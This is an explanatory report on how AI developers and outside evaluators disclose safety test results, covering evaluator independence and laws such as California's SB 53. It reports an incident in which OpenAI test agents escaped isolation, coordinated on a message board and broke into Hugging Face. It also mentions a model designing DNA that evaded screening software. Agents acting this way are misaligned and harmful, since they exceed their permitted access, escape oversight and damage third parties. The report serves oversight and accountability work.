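A developer that publishes its evidence and reasoning in good time may still need to withhold some details. The full questions and answers from a biological test would help a virologist judge the test, but they might also help someone who wanted to make a virus. The developer can show such details to an independent body instead of publishing them. To judge that body's work, readers need to know what it saw, what it found and how freely it could report its findings.

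### Reasons to leave something out

Information hazards are the most serious reason to withhold details. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons, details of critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also warns of attention hazards. A publication creates an attention hazard if it draws attention to a dangerous use of AI, even without explaining how to do it.

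Evaluators can often report a finding without the details that would help an attacker. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of whether the model could design genetic sequences that get past the screening software of companies that sell DNA. A version without trained refusals usually succeeded against one commercial program. The public summary says that the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, which helps readers judge how worrying the result is. It names neither the method nor the program, so an attacker learns very little from it.

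Test questions lose their value if they leak into a model's training data. SecureBio therefore keeps some questions private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it shares. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't tell which tasks to train for.

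Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding details, because the benefit goes mainly to the developer and almost any detail could qualify. Some are real, though, since a rival could learn from a company's training methods or train its own model to imitate long samples of another model's reasoning.

An unfixed weakness is a reason to delay publication. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, generally allows at most 60 days between telling a developer about a security flaw in a public system and publishing it. Transluce and the developer can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw. Transluce doesn't promise the same notice for flaws in behaviour, such as deception or flattery. These may have no quick fix, and publishing them may help customers choose a safer product without helping attackers.

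| Reason | What the developer may need to leave out | What it can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Detailed attack scenarios, dangerous questions and answers, full transcripts | The type of attacker, a question with the dangerous parts removed, the scores |
| Leaked questions | The question set and answer key | The number of questions, their subject and format, the overall score |
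| Trade secret | Training methods, specialised software, long samples of the model's reasoning | Hours spent on elicitation, number of attempts, types of tool |
| Unrepaired weakness | A working attack | How often testers succeeded, and when the details will follow |

None of these reasons normally justifies leaving out the margin of error, the human baseline or the time that testers had.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

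The Frontier Model Forum sorts information about biological tests by who should see it:

| Tier | Audience | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | For example, government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, details of elicitation |
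| Private | The developer and others who need the information to prevent harm, such as some government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test sets |

The tiers are recommendations, and the Forum expects exceptions. Some items can move to another tier depending on the result. For instance, a developer can share a weakness in the private tier with more people after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

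Suppose that Model K's developer also tested the model's knowledge of virology, and published only what the public tier recommends:

> We tested whether Model K could find mistakes in virology procedures, using a private set of multiple-choice questions. We print one question below with the virus's name removed. Model K answered 45% correctly, and ten virologists averaged 50%. We rate the biological risk as medium without safeguards and low with them. The test did not measure practical laboratory skill, and it was too small to detect differences of a few points.

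This account is better than many that developers have published, because it includes a sample question, a human baseline and some limitations. But a reader can't tell whether 45 percent is close to the most that Model K can do. The testers may have tried only one simple prompt, and a determined attacker might get 65 percent. The reader also doesn't know whether the developer was worried about beginners or trained biologists, or why the developer concluded from these scores that the risk is "low".

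Most of the missing facts appear in STREAM's criteria:

| What a reader needs | The Forum's public tier | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| A sample question | Yes, with dangerous details removed | Yes, with dangerous details removed |
| The attacker and the route to harm | In general terms at most | A short description |
| The elicitation | Possibly the hours spent and general techniques | Techniques, tools, attempts and limits |
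| The number of runs and the uncertainty | Only general advice on analysis and statistical power | Yes |
| How the results support the conclusion | A general risk level | The reasoning |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Not on the list | Yes |

The gap on elicitation matters most, because a negative result is much less reassuring if the testers made little effort. The Forum notes that many experts wanted developers to publish these details, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. UK AISI's summary of discussions on the subject also leaves open how much evaluators should share. Anthropic's account of its RNA test for Opus 5 describes the attempts, computing time and tools, which suggests that developers can publish a lot about elicitation without much risk.

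The public tier therefore shows what kind of test a developer ran and roughly how the model did, but it usually doesn't give enough detail to support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness for these claims. Outsiders need the details to find the mistake if such a claim is false, and the details can't reveal much of a threat if it is true.

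The Forum also accepts that researchers may publish little more than a general risk level when a model crosses a danger threshold. This is reasonable because the details of a dangerous model's answers are more hazardous than those of a harmless one. But if developers publish long reports on safe models and short ones on dangerous models, anyone, including attackers, will be able to tell from the length alone that a model is dangerous. Customers and regulators will also have the least evidence about the models that worry them most. A developer can largely avoid these problems by deciding before the test which details it will publish, and then leaving out only those that the result has made hazardous.

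### Statements from someone who has seen the rest

McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to withhold hazardous details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, provides an attestation. The developer must also confirm in the model report that it gave that body the specific information it left out. The developer can do this for any detail it reasonably believes would be harmful to publish, even one STREAM doesn't list as sensitive.

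How much an attestation helps depends on what the outside body is willing to put in writing. Suppose that Model K's developer has withheld the attack scenario, most of the virology questions and its best prompts. An institute could write:

> We reviewed Model K's biological evaluations before release and gave the developer our feedback.

Or it could write:

> Between 2 and 13 March, two virologists and an engineer from our institute read the full attack scenario, all 60 questions and answers, and the prompts that the developer has withheld. The scenario matches the public summary. The published sample question is easier than most of the others. We marked 200 of the model's 1,200 answers ourselves and disagreed with the developer's mark on six. The developer made a reasonable effort with its prompts but did not try further training, which could raise the score by several points. We asked the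 developer to list every biological test of Model K, and it listed nine. Seven are in the report, and the other two gave similar results. We did not run the model or examine its safeguards. The developer did not pay us. It checked this statement for sensitive details and removed nothing.

The institute could sign the short statement after an hour's phone call, even if its feedback was that the test was useless. The longer statement gives readers several facts they could not have found themselves, some unwelcome to the developer. They learn that the sample question makes the test look easier than it is, so a score of 45 percent is more impressive than it seems, and that further training might enable the model to outscore the virologists. They also learn that the institute has no opinion on the safeguards.

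Suppose that 100 model reports leave out details, and that in 20 of them the details would undermine the developer's conclusion. If an institute confirms only that a review took place, it can sign all 100, and the chance that a signed report has a hidden problem is still 20 percent. If the institute checks the details, catches 80 percent of the problems and refuses to sign those reports, it will sign 84. Only four of these have a hidden problem, so the chance falls to about 5 percent.

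The calculation depends on the institute being able and willing to refuse. Readers can't judge that from the findings, so the attestation should also describe the institute's relationship with the developer.

### What to disclose about an outside evaluator

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist for the circumstances of an evaluation. The writer should cover:

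- who the evaluators were, including their expertise and background;
- what they tested, and what change to the model would make the findings out of date;
- how they tested it and interpreted the scores;
- what access, computing, time and money they had;
- how they were chosen and paid;
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors.

For each of these, the writer should also justify the choices, state the assumptions behind them and admit their limits. The information can go in an ordinary system card, and evaluators can describe their backgrounds without giving their names.

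Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each item to see how much of this was already common. The scale ran from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection or payment.

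Developers wrote 13 of these reports, and a company that tests its own model may see no need to explain who paid. But the seven from outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AISI) all scored 0 for selection and payment too. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and measure only what the reports disclosed, so a 0 doesn't show that anyone had a conflict of interest, only that readers couldn't tell from the report.

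When the developer controls access to the model, the report should give more detail about what the developer changed or removed, because a small edit can turn a warning into reassurance. It should also be specific about whether the evaluator was free to publish. If an evaluator needs the developer's permission, its silence may mean that it found nothing, or that it found something and the developer refused permission to publish.

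The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard for these matters called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes how it applies the standard in its own work:

- Access: it asks for a version close to the one the developer will release and another without safeguards, and reports which it got.
- Conflicts of interest: it discloses whether the developer paid, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
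- Independence: it chooses the methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
- Methods: it discloses the tests, tools, settings and results, and any effect that limited access had on its judgement.
- Sensitive information: it removes hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and says whether the removals affect its conclusions.

Developers can read SecureBio's reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it makes the model look bad. SecureBio decides which biological details are hazardous by checking them against a set of requests that models should refuse, or by consulting people in universities, civil society and government.

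SecureBio also publishes its own reports, partly so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Its report on GPT-5.5 gives its dates of access to the model, 2 to 9 April 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it discloses that OpenAI switched off its biological content filters and suggested ways to get the best performance, but that SecureBio kept control of the methods. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards and found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. SecureBio could publish this unflattering comparison whether or not OpenAI mentioned it.

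AEF-1 does not remove every restriction on what evaluators can publish. Transluce, which also follows it, warns that a binding non-disclosure agreement may prevent Transluce from applying its usual policy on publishing flaws. An evaluator that has signed such an agreement should say so in its report and describe the restrictions as fully as it can.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI brought in METR to study what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good example of how to report on work like this,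 because it covers the terms of the investigation as well as the findings:

| Subject | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the agents, one of them added at OpenAI's request; nothing on the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach or OpenAI's response |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
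| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers; no chance to run the main model involved |
| Edits | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms, and suggested other changes |

METR also checked how much of the evidence it had. It had nearly all the messages on the main board, so it could pick some at random and check whether it had transcripts from the agents that wrote them. On the second visit, when it had about 285 transcripts, it found few of those agents, and it told OpenAI that it might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, and invited METR back to study a fuller set. The final set covered a little over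 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board during the main week. If METR had not reported the gap, OpenAI would have had less reason to close it, and readers might have taken a partial sample for the whole.

OpenAI mainly restricted quotation from the agents' written reasoning. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. It also marked where OpenAI had removed parts of agents' names and some figures. Cotra, one of the investigators, adds that METR withheld its code as well as its prompts.

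At the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. OpenAI could cut non-public information, but if it had cut something important and the two sides hadn't agreed on how to describe it, METR could have used this statement to tell readers. OpenAI would therefore have lost some credibility by making an unreasonable cut. The arrangement still isn't fully independent, because readers have to trust METR's view of what was important.

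METR also acknowledged pressures on its own judgement. OpenAI's feedback led it to make corrections and to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR wrote that it was aware the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its substantive conclusions. A reader might reasonably trust the facts but suspect that a completely independent author would have been harsher on OpenAI.

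The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that METR missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR noticed no lies in their work but couldn't rule them out. Any outside evaluator that uses the developer's model to examine evidence should disclose this, since the model may share the faults under investigation.

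Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the evidence in the report about as well as she can. That may be true of the evidence METR published, but readers can't search the other transcripts for passages that would support a different conclusion.

According to The Decoder, METR has also said that a more thorough investigation would require, among other things, being able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR interviewed staff and had most of the relevant transcripts, but it couldn't run the main model and didn't study how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

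OpenAI published its own account the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen that account in advance and did not check its claims. Readers who knew only that "METR investigated the incident" could easily have assumed that METR had checked them.

### Unequal power and conflicts of interest

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that, according to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then got only four. SecureBio published these figures. Disclosing bad terms doesn't improve them, but it lets readers know that the evaluation may have missed problems that a longer one would have found.

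Others described similar pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and wants laws to require outside evaluations. An evaluator that rejects a company's terms may lose access, and the company can look for a less demanding evaluator. A shared standard would make it harder for companies to find one if most good evaluators insisted on the standard, but SecureBio's four days with Astra suggest that AEF-1 doesn't yet have that much influence.

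Evaluators can also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing encourages "a cordial relationship" with them. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on the evaluation have close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave only people who don't understand the systems. Disclosing past jobs and friendships is a reasonable compromise, but someone with a large financial interest in the result should not do the evaluation.

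In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. This could solve much of the problem of limited time and access. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, so a harsh evaluation could damage a product that Accenture helps to sell.

The developers have said little of substance in reply. Anthropic did not respond to NPR, and Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the possible conflict. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators. The industry's general position, in the technical report by Frontier Model Forum (2025), is that outside assessments can add independence and expertise "where appropriate". That wording is sensible for a small update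 to a weak model, but it also lets a developer decide that a dangerous model needs no outside assessment.

OpenAI gave METR a more specific reason for limiting access. When METR first proposed a broader set of data, OpenAI said reconstructing it would take substantial extra time, and METR agreed to continue with what it had as long as it could describe the gaps. This explanation was reasonable while the investigation was still under way, and it became more convincing when OpenAI later supplied most of the missing transcripts.

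Anthropic could answer the question about Accenture in its next system card by describing the other contract, stating whether the evaluators' pay or promotion depends on it, and saying who can end the evaluation. If Accenture also published its own findings, readers could see whether it was willing to criticise a company whose products it promotes.

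## What laws and voluntary agreements require

California law requires a developer as large as Anthropic to summarise how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's most serious risks, but does not require it to disclose its other business with them. Most of the new rules on AI testing similarly make developers publish something about a subject but let them decide how much detail to give. By the end of 2026, three US states and the European Union had adopted such rules, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

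| Instrument | What the public gets | What an authority gets | When | What the developer may leave out | Maximum penalty for a false or misleading statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Existence of assessments and a summary of results; no set amount of detail on scope | Summaries of risks from internal use | Public report by release day; internal-use summaries usually every three months | Trade secrets and details that would harm security or public safety, with a reason | $1 million per violation |
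| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315: reports | As in California, but machine-readable | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in New York |
| Illinois, SB 315: audit (from 2028) | A summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report on compliance | The redacted copy | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it | As in California | As in New York |
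| EU AI Act and code of practice | At most, a high-level summary of results and safeguards | Scope, results and reasoning in full | To the AI Office by market release; no fixed date for the public | From the public version, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission when it requests information |
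| White House accord | Nothing | Nothing | No deadline | Everything | None |

### California's transparency reports

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

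A large developer must publish a framework, which is a policy on how it assesses and manages these risks. By the day it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it made under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework.

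A system card that contains these summaries is enough. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, so they do not have to disclose whether they ran any safety tests.

The phrase "under its framework" makes a developer's legal duties depend on what its framework promises. If the framework promises a cyberattack test, the developer breaks the law by skipping the test or leaving its result out of the report. A developer that promises only to "assess cyber risks by appropriate means" has much more freedom. Contrary to its drafters' intent, the law therefore gives careful developers a reason to make their frameworks vaguer.

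Giving a few vetted customers access to a model counts as releasing it, but using it inside the company does not. For internal use, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, legislators removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

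A developer may remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible for long documents, but a developer that writes a very short summary has nothing to remove, so it never has to explain what it left out.

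SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike securities law, which protects investors, this ban protects everyone. Large developers also have less reason to stay silent, because publishing no report breaks a separate rule. But only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the hospital attacked with Model K's help would need another law to sue under.

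### What a "summary" can mean

SB 53 doesn't define "summary". An analysis of the bill by the California Legislature describes the report as stating whether the model reached any risk thresholds, which suggests a low minimum. Model K's developer could arguably comply in about 40 words:

> Under our framework, we assessed whether Model K creates catastrophic risks from cyberattacks or biological weapons. It did not reach our threshold for either. Third-party evaluators took part in some of this work. We also completed the other steps in our framework.

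This text covers all four items and gives a kind of result. But a reader learns nothing about what the thresholds were, how close the model came to them or which tests the outsiders saw. An informative summary needs about 150 words:

> We assessed Model K for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without trained refusals, it broke into an average of 6 of 40 simulated company networks (95% confidence interval: 4 to 8). Our previous model averaged 3, and professional security testers averaged 22. Our threshold is 8, so Model K may be close to it, and we have applied the safeguards we require above that level. Testers got past these safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts. No outside party checked the cyberattack test. In a test of 60 virology questions, Model K answered 45% correctly and ten virologists averaged 50%. That test can't detect differences of a few percentage points. An outside institute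 read all the questions and re-marked a sample of the answers. We have withheld most of the questions because they could help someone make a virus. Nine reviewers had the results for 15 days before release, and two wanted a longer test.

The ban on misleading statements may prevent the worst short summaries. Because the margin of error reaches the threshold, the attorney general could argue that "it did not reach our threshold" is a half-truth. The developer would reply that the average was 6 and that it followed its own rule in good faith. It is hard to predict who would win. The law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in disclosure, but explicitly does not require them to.

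### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amended act requires the same four summaries as California's SB 53, in almost the same words. It also requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" in their frameworks, which SB 53 does not.

The original RAISE Act required developers to detail their testing procedures in a safety protocol but did not require a transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments therefore removed an explicit requirement to disclose the scope of testing and added one to summarize results. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York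 Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York kept a power that California lacks, under which a new office in its Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. The office could use this power to specify what a summary must contain, without waiting for legislators to change the Act.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires the four summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would help outsiders compare many reports, but the Act doesn't say which facts the file must contain, so a developer could still report only that a model "did not reach our threshold".

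The larger change is an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its signed report must cover:

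- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports and statements;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, in detail;
- the names of those who took part, and any conflicts of interest;
- how the audit was done and what kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

The audit checks whether the developer followed the rules, not whether the model is safe. An auditor could confirm that Model K's developer ran every promised test and published the 40-word summary, and find no violation. But the rules also ban misleading statements, so an auditor who had seen the full results could object if the summary gave a false impression.

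Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the copy to the state. Because the auditor writes the report, the developer can't avoid the redaction rules by writing less. But the developer chooses the redactions and may bind the auditor to confidentiality. The Act doesn't require the auditor to confirm that the redactions are fair, though METR did so for its investigation at OpenAI. State officials can ask for access, but the developer may redact their version too.

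According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, most of the Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins in 2028. In the first year, Illinois will therefore depend on frameworks that developers publish because of other states' laws.

### The European model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses such a risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a way to meet these duties. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies don't have to sign the code and can show that they comply by other means.

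A signatory must send a model report to the Commission's AI Office before placing the model on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the report details how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. The code itself is much more specific. It requires the report to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and describe how the company ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human baselines. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is better than one sample question chosen by the developer.

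The AI Office gets the scope, results and reasoning, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version on time.

The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The company doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that, under the code's rules, counts as at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The code's separate transparency chapter, also from the European Commission (2025), deals with documents for the AI Office and for companies that build products on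 the model, rather than for the public.

European officials may therefore know far more about a model than California officials do. The European public is entitled to less information than Californians are, though in practice anyone in Europe can read the reports that companies publish to comply with SB 53. Full disclosure to an authority helps the public most if the authority acts on bad results or publishes its own conclusions, and the code doesn't commit it to doing either.

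### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

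- internal controls that monitor the model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The external auditor reports its findings to the board committee, according to the accord's clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings, give them to the government or announce that an audit took place. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet to agree on standards.

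The accord may well improve safety, because a board that reads an outsider's criticism every year has less excuse for ignoring it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology, but the public never sees the criticism and so can't draw much confidence from it.

If the auditor helps to assess a new model's catastrophic risks, California's SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of the auditor's involvement. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit of its controls might break the state's ban on misleading statements about managing these risks.

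### Places with no duty to publish

The UK has no law that requires developers to publish safety evaluations. AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation. It reported in detail on Mythos Preview, but the public had no right to those results.

China requires more, but it doesn't require developers to tell the public about dangerous capabilities. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer services to the public that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These checks mostly cover prohibited content. Z.ai, for example, could release GLM-5.2 without publishing test results on cyberattacks or safeguards.

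Developers may still have duties outside their home countries. New York's Act applies to frontier models that operate even partly in the state, so a large enough Chinese or British developer with users there would have to publish the four summaries.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only the Californian and European duties had begun by December 2026. The European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls started on 2 August. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have publicly fined or sued a developer over its account of safety tests. This is weak evidence that developers comply, since both sets of rules are new and outsiders can't easily tell when a developer has left out a result. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

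The American fines are also small. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Suppose that publishing a bad result would cost Model K's developer $50 million in delayed sales. Even if the developer were sure to be fined $1 million for hiding the result, hiding it would still be cheaper, though the damage to its reputation might change that. If the developer had annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine for misleading the Commission would be $300 million. A one-in-five chance of paying that would be an expected loss of $60 million, which is more than the $50 million in delayed sales.

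Little official guidance exists on how to write a summary. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027, but "summary" is not one of the terms they cover. A new federal task force has 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

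Two other measures could lead to stronger checks. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license outside organisations to audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

### The case for light duties

Most of these laws started out stricter. California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes New York's changes partly to pressure from the technology industry. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, but there are also serious arguments for such rules.

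One objection to requiring disclosure is cost, since a company may have to write careful reports for several governments. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, as the state laws largely do. The objection is weaker for a company with over $500 million in revenue that has already run the tests. The three states use nearly identical wording, so one report can satisfy most of their requirements.

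A better argument is that nobody yet knows which tests are best. If a law had required a particular virology benchmark in 2024, developers might still be reporting it after every model had outscored the experts. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went out of date in much the same way. But a law can require developers to disclose facts about a test without choosing the test for them. Whatever a developer measures, readers need to know which version of the model it tested, how many attempts it made and what the score was compared with. New York's office could require these facts by regulation and revise the list as methods change.

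Audits are harder to standardise because they depend on skilled people. MultiState sees the Illinois delay until 2028 as time to build the necessary expertise, and that seems reasonable.

The strongest argument for light duties is that fear of lawsuits could lead developers to run fewer tests or let lawyers write most of their reports. The state laws reduce this risk by protecting reasonable statements made in good faith and by allowing only the attorney general to enforce the laws. They can't remove it, because people can still sue under other laws. Legislators could also prevent courts from treating the publication of a bad result as an admission of fault, while leaving developers liable for harm they cause. They would then have to specify the dangers that every developer must test for, because otherwise a developer could still protect itself by promising fewer tests in its framework.

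Some critics think even strict disclosure rules would be too weak. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies themselves report rising biological and cyber risks. SB 53 does let a developer publish an alarming result and release the model anyway, if the developer's own framework allows it. That is a good argument for adding other rules, but it doesn't justify vague summaries, since a regulator would need the detailed results to stop a dangerous release.

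## Grading a published report

A 40-word summary of test results may satisfy California's law just as well as an informative one, so readers have to tell the difference themselves. They don't need to study every page. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 is 210 pages long, but only about 16 of those pages cover the tests for chemical and biological weapons.

### A procedure for readers

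1. Find the list of tests and compare it with the list in the developer's previous report.
2. Mark each test as existence, scope or results, according to the most that the report discloses about it.
3. For each test that matters to the conclusion, check which version of the model took it, which safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried.
4. Look for the number of questions and runs, the margin of error, and a human or other baseline.
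5. Start from the developer's conclusion and work back to the scores that support it.
6. Write down what is missing and whether the developer gives a reason.

Comparing lists matters because a developer could quietly drop a test that went badly. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a table with results for ten biological tests, including two that the company is retiring. The card also names three cyberattack tests that OpenAI has retired and explains why, so readers can judge the reasons for themselves. Two were saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and newer tests replaced the third.

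A reader who marks each test can see how much of a long section discloses only that tests exist. Astra's biology section mentions "previous wet-lab uplift studies" but gives no design or result, so a reader should mark them as existence until a result appears elsewhere. Anthropic writes that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, but the public version of its August risk report omits many of the measures behind this claim.

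Even in a careful report, it can be hard to tell which version of the model was tested. Anthropic says at the start of its risk findings summary that all the evaluations in the section used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several of the biological scores came from an earlier version without trained refusals. The report also describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. When two statements conflict, the one closest to the description of the test is usually more reliable.

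The same answers can also produce different scores depending on how a report counts refusals. Astra scored 55.78 percent on OpenAI's 322 virology questions, or 63.11 percent if refusals count as correct. SecureBio's virology score for Astra, in the same card, excludes the questions that the model refused. Applied to OpenAI's questions, that method would give a score of about 60 percent. A reader who compares scores from two reports has to check that both treat refusals the same way.

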